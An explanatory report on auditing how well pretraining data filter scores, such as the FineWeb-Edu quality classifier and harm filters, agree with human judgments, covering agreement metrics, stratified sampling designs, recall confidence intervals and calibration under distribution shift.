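# Auditing agreement between pretraining filter scores and human judgments at web scale

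## What is a filter score, and whose judgment should it match?

A pretraining filter is a program that selects which documents a language model learns from. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Much of this text comes from a crawl, a large automatic download of web pages. The best-known public source is Common Crawl, whose August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

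A raw crawl makes poor training text because it is full of menus, advertisements, keyword lists and copies of other pages, and training on each token takes computing time. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every method of selecting text into two parts: a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses the number to make a decision. A filter score is a number of this kind produced by a classifier. The simplest selection mechanism is a threshold, which keeps the documents on one side and removes the rest. Some developers also use the score to decide how many times to repeat a text in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the training data for the open model Olmo 3 left out the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times.

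The developer Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages for its model Beam, and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). General English text made up 101 trillion tokens of what remained. Further deduplication and filtering reduced this text to 6.7 trillion tokens, and the last cut, of 55%, used a learned quality score. Filtering may not always help, however. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a large enough model, trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered pool than on the filtered versions.

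Developers use quality filters to keep text that is useful for training, such as tutorials and explanations, and harm filters to remove toxic, sexual, dangerous or otherwise unwanted text. Both can run on the same pages. For a Hindi model, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used one language model to rate 320,000 documents for educational usefulness and, separately, for toxicity. Harm filters vary more in how they work, from bare lists of slurs to trained classifiers, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines both. The harm score in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has six levels, from safe (0) to severe (5). *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language, regardless of how toxic that language's web pages were overall.

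A quality filter that fails to recognise a good page excludes it from the training data, while a harm filter that fails to recognise a harmful page lets it in.

### From a rubric to a threshold

The best-documented quality score is the one used to build FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they filtered it from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They began with a written rubric for scoring a page from 0 to 5 by adding up points. A page earns the first point for some basic information on educational topics, even if it also contains advertisements. It earns the third if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fifth is for outstanding teaching material at primary or grade-school level, free of "non-educational or complex content".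 The developers chose the school level so that highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers, would not score highest.

A large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then applied the rubric to 460,000 pages sampled at random from a single crawl of early 2024. This teacher model wrote a short justification and a total score for each page.

Nobody runs a teacher of that size on the whole crawl. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu alone, the small part that passed the filter, would cost about $46 million with Google's Gemini Flash. Penedo and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to imitate the teacher. It consists of an existing embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and a single linear layer, which turns those numbers into a score. Running it over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz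 (2026) note in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that the embedding model reads at most 512 tokens, so a long page's score depends only on its first few hundred words.

To set the threshold, the developers rounded the scores to whole numbers, trained small language models on the text that passed at various cut-offs, and chose 3 because it gave the best average benchmark results. With rounding, a page needs a raw score of only about 2.5 to pass.

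People wrote the rubric but had little role after that. The teacher model produced the labels, and the developers checked the classifier against more of the teacher's labels, which they treated as ground truth. They used benchmarks to choose the threshold. Later work has continued this pattern. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same rubric, adding only the language of the page. When developers do ask people for ratings, they may not ask many. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), one master's student rated 100 documents.

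### Where agreement can fail

The rubric may poorly describe what the developers want. They want text that makes a better model, but the FineWeb-Edu rubric rewards text that suits a school classroom, so an excellent graduate-level proof would probably lose points. A person who applied the rubric faithfully would agree with the score and also discard the proof. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports a similar problem with a general-purpose rubric applied to code, where tidy boilerplate got high marks, probably because the rubric treated conventional code as good code.

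The teacher may not apply the rubric as people would. On 100 pages with unusually unstable scores, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's human raters gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than those from a Llama teacher using the same rubric.

The classifier may in turn respond to something other than what the teacher scored. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model reword 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information the same. The mean score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages crossed the threshold. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since the rubric rewards clear organisation, and the teacher may share the classifier's bias toward encyclopedic prose.

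Some filters are trained with an extra step. For Turkish, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a language model that scored about 6,000 documents, a mid-sized classifier trained on those scores, and a much faster classifier trained on the mid-sized one's decisions. The two classifiers agreed on 94.4% of documents, but the mid-sized classifier matched the language model's exact score 70.7% of the time, and neither figure measures agreement with human judgments.

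The last gap, known as domain shift, is the difference between the text that somebody checked and the text that the filter scores in use. Penedo and colleagues checked the classifier on held-out pages from the same 2024 crawl as the training pages, but FineWeb goes back to at least 2013. Hugging Face warns on the documentation page, *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, that the classifier may perform differently on other datasets.

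Whose judgment the score should match depends on which of these gaps an auditor wants to test. Raters who work from the rubric can expose a bad teacher or a bad classifier, but not a bad rubric. To test the rubric, the auditor has to find people who are in a position to answer the developer's real question, such as whether a model should learn from this page, and ask them that. Even these people may disagree. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use, whether particular texts in it were appropriate for a language model to produce, and the three hardly agreed at all.

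### What a mismatch does to the training data

A tired human reader makes scattered mistakes, which largely even out over billions of pages. But a filter applies one threshold to every document, so the kinds of text it scores too low go missing from the training data, and the kinds it scores too high are overrepresented.

Deas and colleagues estimated that documents in African American Language make up 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop in share. The estimate is rough because an automatic classifier identified the documents, and native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents it picked from another corpus. Results from trained models show a smaller effect in the same direction. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised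 perplexity from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 on a comparison set of tweets labelled "white". Most of the increase therefore reflects worse prediction of tweets in general, with a smaller additional effect for the dialect.

None of this yet proves that the classifier disagrees with people, because a person applying a grade-school rubric would also give most tweets a low score. People would have to rate the same documents to show which ones the classifier removes by mistake and which ones the rubric is meant to exclude.

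A score can also be useful without matching anyone's judgment. Filtering for FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, from 33% to 37%, and that gain would be just as real if teachers found the pages worthless. Some quality scores have no rubric at all. The developer picks a set of good text and trains a classifier to tell it apart from the crawl. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a document *x* as

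s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_good(x) is the probability of the document in the good set and p_crawl(x) its probability in the crawl. Only the ratio of the two matters, so a document can score high by being unlike the crawl without being typical of the good set. In their experiments stricter filtering generally improved benchmark results. Yet for every good set but one, filtering beyond a certain point made the models worse at predicting the good set itself.

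Classifiers also differ from one another in what they score highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one from another dataset, DCLM, and found that their lists of the 1,000 highest-ranked web domains had only 368 in common. Reflection's developers concluded that agreement with human judgments does not necessarily predict how efficiently a model trains, and they tested their classifiers for both.

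### Counting agreement

Hugging Face has published enough counts to calculate the usual measures. The counts compare the classifier with its teacher on 46,867 held-out pages, so the teacher replaces the human raters that a proper audit would use. This table shows the totals at the threshold of 3.

| | Teacher: 3 or more | Teacher: below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier keeps | 2,679 | 834 | 3,513 |
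| Classifier removes | 1,660 | 41,694 | 43,354 |
| Total | 4,339 | 42,528 | 46,867 |

*Prevalence* is the share of documents that truly belong to the class of interest, 4,339 of 46,867, or 9.3%. *Precision* is the share of the filter's selections that the raters also put in the class, 2,679 of 3,513, or 76%. *Recall* is the share of the class that the filter selects, 2,679 of 4,339, or 62%. The classifier therefore removes more than a third of the pages its teacher would keep.

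Raw agreement hides this because educational pages are rare. The classifier and teacher agree on 95% of pages, but a filter that removed every page would still agree with the teacher on 91%. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.65, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers' headline figure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82%, but the counts give only 68% for the educational class. The higher figure looks like an average of that 68% and the 97% for all other pages, which are easier to classify.

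A *calibration* curve shows, for each score, the share of documents that raters put in the class. In these counts, that share rises from 0.2% at a score of 1 to 14% at 2, 73% at 3 and 98% at 4. Nearly all the educational pages lost to the filter scored 2, just below the threshold.

*ROC-AUC*, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random document from the class scores higher than a random document from outside it, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means a random order and 1 means a perfect one. The same counts give 0.94.

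A classifier can have an AUC of 0.94 and a recall of 62% on the same pages because the two metrics measure different things. An audit can check whether the score ranks documents as people do, using AUC for yes-or-no labels and a rank correlation such as Spearman's for graded ones. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, argue that for filtering a crawl the ranking matters much more than the exact scores, which seems right as long as the developer is free to move the threshold. However, how well the rankings agree depends heavily on the pages. Reflection's developers got an AUC of 0.52 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier on a small set of pages hand-picked to provoke failures, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects.

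An audit can also use precision, recall and kappa to measure whether the threshold keeps the same pages people would. A score that ranks pages in the same order as people can still fail this test. If a teacher scored every page 0.77 points too high, the ranking would not change, but a threshold of 3 would let in pages that people rate at 2.23.

An auditor can also check whether the error is spread evenly, which no overall figure will show. If a dialect makes up 1% of the crawl and the filter gets every page of it wrong, overall agreement drops by at most one percentage point. To detect the failure, the auditor needs human ratings for a separate, large enough sample of pages in that dialect, and can then compare the filter's calibration curve on those pages with its curve on the rest of the crawl.

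## How should documents be chosen for people to rate?

The easiest plan is to draw a simple random sample, in which every document in the crawl has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled documents that raters put in the class of interest is then an unbiased estimate of that class's prevalence in the crawl. But when the class is rare, raters spend nearly all their time on documents outside it. If one page in 1,000 is dangerous, a team that rates 2,000 pages will find about two, far too few to estimate what share of dangerous pages a filter catches.

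Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, work out how the cost grows. For a simple random sample of n labelled documents, the variance of the estimated recall is roughly

R(1 − R) / (nπ),

where R is the true recall and π the prevalence. The product nπ is the expected number of positives in the sample. All the other labels contribute nothing to the recall estimate, and a class half as common needs twice as many labels. The matching formula for raw agreement does not contain π, so a few hundred random labels give a fairly precise figure, but as with the FineWeb-Edu counts, that figure can hide a low recall. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter for toxic comments on news sites that was right about nearly 95% of all comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

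Sampling only flagged text finds positives much faster, and it is the right method for measuring precision, which depends only on flagged documents. Recall also depends on the positives that the filter missed. Suppose a harm filter flags 50 million documents out of a billion, and raters agree with the filter on 40% of them, or 20 million. If the other 950 million documents contain no positives, recall is 100%. If 1% of them are positives, recall is 68%, and if 5% are, it is 30%. The labels from flagged text would be the same in all three cases, so the classifier audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which sampled only flagged text, could not measure recall.

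### Sampling by score

Stratified sampling lets the auditor choose how many labels to collect for each kind of text, then corrects the estimates for that choice. Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, adapted the method to classifiers that run on the whole web.

1. Run the filter on the whole crawl, cut the range of scores into bands, and count the documents in each band. One of the cuts should fall exactly at the threshold.
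2. Draw a random sample within each band. The samples can be of any size, so a small band full of positives can get as many labels as a huge one.
3. Have people label the sampled documents without seeing the scores.
4. Multiply each band's share of positives by the number of documents in the band, and add up the results.

The last step gives estimates for the whole crawl. Let N be the number of documents in the crawl and F the number that the filter flags, both known exactly. In band h there are N_h documents, of which people label n_h and find a share p_h to be positive. The estimated number of positives above the threshold, A, is the sum of N_h × p_h over the flagged bands. The estimated number of missed positives, B, is the same sum over the bands below the threshold. Then

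prevalence = (A + B) / N

precision = A / F

recall = A / (A + B).

Each band adds N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h to the variance of A or of B, depending on its side of the threshold. The variances of the three estimates follow:

Var(prevalence) = (Var A + Var B) / N²

Var(precision) = Var A / F²

Var(recall) ≈ (B² Var A + A² Var B) / (A + B)⁴.

The last formula comes from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, which Webber (2012) wrote for lawyers searching millions of documents for evidence. The formula is approximate because recall is a ratio of two estimates. The arithmetic is the same for a quality filter, with kept text in place of flagged text.

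As Wei and colleagues point out, people make the final decision on every sampled document, so a poor or unfair classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The estimate applies only to the crawl in which the auditor counted the bands. Applying it to new text requires further assumptions, which Wu and Resnick (2024) set out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*.

### A worked example

Suppose a harm filter has scored a crawl of one billion documents. The auditor divides the scores into four bands, with the filter's threshold between the second and third, and has people label 500 documents from each band.

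| Score band | Documents | Labels | Positives found | Share positive | Estimated positives in the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (not flagged) | 900 million | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.8 million |
| Low (not flagged) | 50 million | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2 million |
| High (flagged) | 40 million | 500 | 150 | 30% | 12 million |
| Highest (flagged) | 10 million | 500 | 400 | 80% | 8 million |
| Total | 1 billion | 2,000 | 571 | | 23.8 million |

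Of the billion documents, 23.8 million are positives, so the prevalence is 2.38%. The filter flags 50 million documents, of which 20 million are positives, so its precision is 40%. Its recall is 20 million out of 23.8 million, or 84%.

Someone who had the 2,000 labels but not the band sizes would get very different results. Recall would appear to be 96% (550 of the 571 positives lie above the threshold), precision 55%, and prevalence 29%. These estimates are wrong because each label in the lowest band represents 1.8 million documents, while each label in the highest band represents only 20,000.

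Weights matter more when the strata differ more in size. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked an automatic judge that selects training data from recordings of AI agents using software. Three people who could not see the judge's scores rated 480 accepted and 480 rejected recordings from 16 applications. They judged 99.0% of the accepted recordings and 5.2% of the rejected ones to be full successes. Reweighting by each application's true acceptance rate gave 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. Agreement was almost the same without weights because the judge accepts about half of all recordings.

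In the crawl example, the recall estimate depends heavily on the one positive found among the 500 documents rated from the lowest band. The estimate would have been 91% with no positives in that sample and 78% with two. The exact 95% interval for one positive in 500 (calculated directly from the binomial distribution) is about 0.005% to 1.1%, which in a band of 900 million documents means between about 46,000 and 10 million missed positives. Even if the figures for the other three bands were perfectly accurate, recall could lie anywhere between about 63% and 91%.

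Rater error makes this worse. Webber warns that when positives are rare, even a low false positive rate among raters can drastically inflate the estimated number of positives. If raters wrongly mark one clean document in 500 as positive, they will on average report one positive in the lowest band even if it contains none. It is therefore worth having several people check every positive from that band.

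The usual shortcut for a 95% confidence interval, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. The variance formula gives recall a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, which makes the interval 71% to 97%. The upper end is barely possible, since the misses in the low band alone limit recall to about 91%, and the lower end is too high. In Webber's simulations of large legal searches, such intervals contained the true recall 86% of the time instead of 95%. For one team in a 2009 search evaluation, the method gave an upper limit of 107%.

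Webber instead recommends a simulation. It draws a plausible number of positives for each band from a probability distribution based on the labels (a beta-binomial, with half a positive and half a negative added to the counts), then calculates recall. It repeats this 40,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. With only the uncertainty in the lowest band included, a close approximation to this method gives a range for recall of about 66% to 90%.

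Small samples also tend to make a filter's recall look higher than it is. Webber gives an example with a true recall of 25%, in which 100 labels on each side of the threshold produce an average estimate of 31%. If raters find no positives below the threshold, the estimated recall is 100%, and this is more likely with a smaller sample. Developers who audit their own filters and report only the estimate therefore have a reason to label fewer documents. Even if raters labeled 500 documents in the lowest band and found no positives, that result would be compatible with up to 6.6 million missed documents.

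### Where to spend the labels

An equal number of labels per band is easy to arrange but rarely the best choice. The standard alternative is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives each band labels in proportion to

N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

The square root is largest when half the documents in a band are positives, and it is zero when all or none are. Large bands and mixed bands therefore get the most labels. If nearly every document in a band would get the same label, a few labels are enough to show that, unless the band is enormous. In the example, Neyman allocation would assign about 1,110, 270, 510 and 110 of the 2,000 labels to the four bands, from lowest to highest.

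This division gives the most precise estimate of prevalence, but not of recall. In the formula for the variance of recall, the uncertainty below the threshold is multiplied by A², and the uncertainty above it by B². When a filter catches most positives, A is much larger than B, so the labels below the threshold matter more. The best division for recall multiplies the Neyman share of each band below the threshold by A and that of each band above it by B. The table below compares five ways to allocate 2,000 labels in the example, assuming the shares in the four bands are the true ones. The last three columns show standard errors in percentage points.

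| Design | Labels, lowest to highest band | Prevalence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 1,800 / 100 / 80 / 20 | 0.34 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| In proportion to band size | 1,800 / 100 / 80 / 20 | 0.26 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Neyman, for prevalence | 1,110 / 270 / 510 / 110 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Best for recall | 1,480 / 360 / 130 / 30 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

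The equal split is the best of the five for precision and the worst for recall, even worse than a simple random sample. Nearly half of the missed positives are in the lowest band, where the equal split uses 500 labels and a random sample uses about 1,800. The equal split can work well when the missed positives are in higher bands. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes on a central bank's talks with firms. In its simulation, the spread of the recall estimate was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with 60 labels from each of ten score bands. Presumably few of the paragraphs this classifier missed had very low scores.

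The best division for estimating recall puts 92% of the labels on text that the filter did not flag. Similarly, Webber found in simulations of filters of varying quality that putting 80% of the labels on unretrieved text and 20% on retrieved text came close to the narrowest possible interval for recall, but left too few labels to estimate precision well. For an auditor who wants both figures, Neyman allocation for prevalence looks like the best compromise among the designs in the table.

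All of this assumes that the auditor already knows the share of positives in each band, but in practice the auditor has to guess it. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) show in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that Neyman allocation based on wrong shares can be worse than simple random sampling for estimating an average such as prevalence, whereas sampling in proportion to band size never is. On one set of images, Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to the images the classifier was confident about, although the classifier's performance on those images varied considerably.

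To get better guesses, Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample in each band, say 50 documents, and use the results to divide up the remaining labels. In a crawl, a pilot of 50 documents from the lowest band in the example would contain no positives nine times out of ten, and Neyman's formula would then assign no labels to that band's 900 million documents. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot. This overstates how mixed the lowest band is by a factor of about three, but the error adds labels where they are most needed. Wei and colleagues also found that bands with equal numbers of documents worked better than bands of equal width on the score scale, and that using too many bands wasted labels on the pilots.

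A second classifier may be able to separate the missed positives in the lowest band from the other documents, which the filter's own score failed to do. When Wei and colleagues tested their keyword filter, they used scores from a separate language model trained to detect toxicity to sort the comments the filter had let through. This saved up to half of the labels with the right choice of bands and allocation, but the worst choices did no better than random sampling. Suppose a second classifier in the crawl example could pick out 90 million of the 900 million lowest-scoring documents, and these contained 1.6 million of the 1.8 million missed positives. Sampling those 90 million separately from the rest would cut the labels needed in the band by more than 60%. Mistakes by the second classifier would not bias the result, because people still label the documents.

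Marchant and Rubinstein go further and update the sampling plan after each batch of labels. Their method gives each document its own probability of selection, initially based on a guess about which documents are informative. It then weights each label to correct for how much the plan over- or under-sampled that document. In their tests it was better than or competitive with four other methods on six of seven tasks. However, it requires raters to work in rounds. Fogliato and colleagues studied plans fixed in advance because organisations typically contract out labelling and have it done all at once.

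### Sites, topics and languages

Score bands make the overall figures more precise, but a language or dialect that makes up 1% of the crawl would still supply only about 20 of 2,000 randomly chosen documents. The auditor can make such a group a separate stratum, divide it into its own score bands, and collect several hundred labels from it. Topics such as medicine or sex education may need the same treatment, because a harm filter may score harmless documents as harmful based on their subject. Weighting each stratum by its true share of the crawl keeps the extra labels from distorting the overall estimate.

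But the number of strata grows quickly. Four score bands, ten languages and five topics make 200 combinations, and 50 labels in each come to 10,000. It is more practical to decide in advance which groups matter most, and to combine languages with topics only where there is reason to expect a problem. The auditor usually needs another classifier to sort a billion documents by language or topic. Its mistakes do not bias the overall figures, but they affect what a result for one group means. For example, a recall figure for "medical pages" covers the pages that the topic classifier labelled as medical, which may not all be medical and may leave some medical pages out.

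Websites raise a different problem. Pages from the same site often share a template, a subject and sometimes an author, so a filter that is wrong about one of them is likely to be wrong about the others. Ten pages from one forum therefore contain less information than ten pages from ten sites. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pages per site and ρ the correlation between pages from the same site. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If an auditor labels ten pages from each of 50 sites and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 500 labels are worth about 135 independent ones. Confidence intervals become 1.9 times as wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction to texts by the same person,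 since a classifier may cope better with one person's way of writing than with another's.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows how the choice of unit affects the interpretation of a count of rare events. On a fixed set of 328 test prompts, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave four responses that were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. This interval does not apply to the rate of harmful responses that users receive, because repeated responses to the same prompt resemble one another. Pages from the same site in a crawl audit resemble one another in the same way.

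When sites contribute different numbers of pages, the auditor can calculate the correction directly from the labels. The method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) subtracts the average from each result, multiplies these differences for every pair of results from the same cluster (here, a site), and sums the products. It then divides the sum by the square of the number of results and adds this term to the ordinary variance. The added term is close to zero if pages from the same site are no more alike than pages from different sites, but if they always agree, each site counts as a single observation. In a stratified audit, the auditor applies the correction within each stratum.

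Whether the correction is necessary depends on how the auditor chose the pages. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that clustering is a design issue and calls for an adjustment when someone samples clusters first and then units within them. An auditor who picks 50 sites and then pages from each therefore needs the correction, while one who picks pages at random from an entire score band can use the ordinary formulas for that crawl, even if some pages come from the same site and look alike.

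Taking only one page per site gives a page on a site with a million pages a far smaller chance of selection than a page on a personal blog. To estimate anything about the whole crawl, the auditor then has to weight each sampled page by the number of pages on its site, and a few very large sites may dominate the result. It is usually better to make each of the largest sites its own stratum and sample pages at random from all the other sites.

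### How many labels a recall claim needs

For a simple random sample, the variance formula at the start of this section can be turned around. To estimate recall to within w on either side, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = R(1 − R) × (1.96 / w)² / π

labels. With the recall of 84% from the worked example and a margin of five percentage points, this requires about 206 positives. At a prevalence of 2.38% the auditor has to label about 8,700 documents to find that many, and at a prevalence of 0.1% about 206,000.

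Wei and colleagues calculated how many labels a simple random sample needs to estimate the prevalence itself to within a fifth of its value. It needs 865 labels when the prevalence is 10%, 9,508 when it is 1%, and 95,941 when it is 0.1%. Halving the margin of error quadruples these numbers.

Stratification reduces the number of labels needed, though often only modestly. In the worked example, the best division of labels for estimating recall would reach the five-point margin with about 5,600 labels instead of 8,700, a reduction of about a third. Dividing the labels equally among the strata would require about 13,200. When Wei and colleagues estimated how many of the comments left up on six Reddit forums were personal attacks, stratified sampling needed between 15% and 42% fewer labels than random sampling. When Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, the reduction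 ranged from none to tenfold, and was largest where they could predict well which images the classifier would get wrong. Predicting which harmful pages a filter will miss is likely to be harder, because a model that could do so reliably would make a better filter.

These totals are for a single recall estimate. Labels from English pages do not make the estimate for Hindi more precise, so an auditor who wants a margin of five points in each of 20 languages, with bands like those in the example, needs about 112,000 labels.

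## Does a score mean the same thing in every part of the crawl?

A calibration curve describes the text from which the auditor drew the labelled sample. In the last section's worked example, raters labelled 30% of the high-band documents harmful. That figure is right for the band as a whole, but it may be wrong for the band's Hindi pages, its forum pages, or next year's crawl. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) notes that a classifier is calibrated with respect to a particular data distribution, and that the usual calibration methods fail when the distribution changes. Moreo also proves that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on new text, predicting its accuracy there, or estimating the prevalence of a class could be used to do the other two, so an auditor cannot avoid the problem by estimating accuracy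 or prevalence instead.

### A change in the mix and a change in prevalence

Two collections of text can differ in which kinds of document they contain, which statisticians call covariate shift. The frequency of each document *x*, written P(x), changes, but people would still label the document the same way, so P(y|x) stays the same for each label *y*. The collections can also differ in how common the class of interest is, which is called label shift or prior probability shift. In this case the prevalence P(y) changes, but the mix of documents within each class, P(x|y), stays the same.

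Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label, using product reviews as an example. A buyer decides whether to recommend a product before writing the review, so the label causes the text and label shift is plausible. Other shoppers judge whether the review is helpful from its content, so the text causes the label and covariate shift is more plausible. They think toxicity is usually like helpfulness, because readers react to the words. Spam looks more like the recommendation, since its author sets out to write spam.

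Under label shift, the prevalence of positives changes but each class keeps its distribution of scores. The filter still flags the same share of positives (its recall) and the same share of negatives, but its precision and calibration curve change. The harm filter in the worked example flags 84% of positives and 3.1% of negatives. If prevalence fell from 2.38% to 0.5%, recall would stay at 84% but precision would drop from 40% to 12%.

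Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*, give the correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. If a share p of the documents at some score used to be positive, the new share is

r₁p / (r₁p + r₀(1 − p)),

where r₁ is the new prevalence divided by the old one, and r₀ is the same ratio for the negatives. In the example, the share of positives falls from 30% to 8% in the high band and from 80% to 45% in the highest.

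Covariate shift can change the calibration curve even though the classifier and every document's label stay the same, because documents of very different kinds can get the same score. Suppose that among pages with a harm score of 0.8, people consider 80% of forum pages harmful but only 20% of medical pages. If forums supply 90% of the pages at that score and medical sites the rest, the curve's value at 0.8 is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If forums supply only 30%, it is 38%.

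Wu and Resnick make the general point that a stable calibration curve requires an assumption beyond covariate shift. The mix of documents at each score must stay the same, or change only in ways that leave the share of positives at that score unchanged.

Even within a single crawl, if a developer sets the threshold at 0.8 because the curve is at 74% there, four in five of the medical pages removed will be harmless.

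Labels can also change when people come to judge the same words differently, which Wu and Resnick call concept drift. Neither correction above helps with this, and only new ratings can reveal it.

### Carrying a calibration to new text

Wu and Resnick's method, Calibrate-Extrapolate, estimates the prevalence of something in many collections when people can label documents from only one.

1. Run the classifier on the first collection, the base, and record how many documents get each score.
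2. Draw a sample spread over the whole range of scores, as in the stratified designs of the last section, and have people label it.
3. Fit a calibration curve to the labels.
4. Combine the curve with the counts from the first step to estimate how many positives and negatives the base contains at each score.
5. Run the classifier on the new collection, the target, and carry over one thing from the base: either the calibration curve or the class-conditional densities, meaning the distribution of scores among positives and the distribution among negatives.

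There are several ways to fit the curve in the third step. Binning divides the scores into bands and uses the share of positives in each. It assumes nothing about the curve's shape, but each band's estimate depends only on that band's labels. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) proves that the accuracy of a binned curve depends on the band with the fewest labels, and recommends bands with equal numbers of labels. Isotonic regression also requires that the curve never fall as the score rises. If two neighbouring bands have equally many labels, and the lower band has 34% positives and the higher one 30%, it sets both to 32%.

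Platt scaling goes further and fits an S-shaped curve,

1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b)),

where s is the score and the labels determine only w and b. Since all the labels contribute to both numbers, Platt scaling needs fewer of them, but it can be badly wrong where the true curve has another shape. This matters most for recall. In the lowest band of the worked example, an error of a tenth of a percentage point amounts to 900,000 documents.

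The class-conditional densities have to come from the fourth step, which is easy to skip. The auditor deliberately oversampled high-scoring documents, so positives in the labelled sample appear to score higher than they do.

In the last step, an auditor who carries over the curve uses it to convert each target document's score into a probability, then averages the probabilities. An auditor who carries over the densities finds the prevalence at which a mixture of the two densities best fits the target's scores. The results can differ widely. Suppose the harm filter in the worked example flags 4% of the next crawl instead of 5%, and the auditor uses only whether the filter flagged each document. If the curve is stable, 40% of flagged documents and 0.4% of the rest are positives, so the prevalence is 2.0%. If the densities are stable, the prevalence is 1.1%, because at a higher prevalence the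 filter would have flagged more documents. At a flag rate of 3%, the first method would give 1.6% and the second would give zero.

Wu and Resnick tested both choices on simulated data. They generated base and target collections of 20,000 items each, labelled up to 200 items from each of ten score bands, and used Platt scaling. The densities were actually stable in half of the simulations, and the curve was stable in the other half. In each half, they tested a strong classifier, whose scores separated the classes well, and a weak one.

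| What was really stable | Classifier | True prevalence, base | True prevalence, target | Estimate carrying the curve | Estimate carrying the densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 20.00% | 60.00% | 52.63% | 60.21% |
| Densities | Weak | 20.00% | 60.00% | 23.91% | 60.51% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.13% | 59.72% | 58.16% | 63.11% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.22% | 33.38% | 33.32% | 97.97% |

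Both classifiers gave good estimates under the right assumption. Under the wrong one, the strong classifier was off by at most about seven percentage points, but the weak one was useless. In the last row, the share of positives rises only from about 27% at a score of 0 to 38% at a score of 1. The target contained many more high-scoring items than the base, although its prevalence was almost the same. If the densities are stable, only a higher prevalence can explain higher scores, and because positives score barely higher than negatives, the increase has to be enormous. The 95% confidence interval, from 91.75% to 100%, accounted for sampling error but not for a wrong assumption, and collecting more labels from the base would only have narrowed it.

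Wu and Resnick applied the method to 3,460 real comments on news stories, posted on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in August 2021. Five crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and the majority decided. The classifier was Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its scores were too high on all three platforms, since fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic according to the raters. The relationship between score and toxicity also differed somewhat by platform, and a comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter/X.

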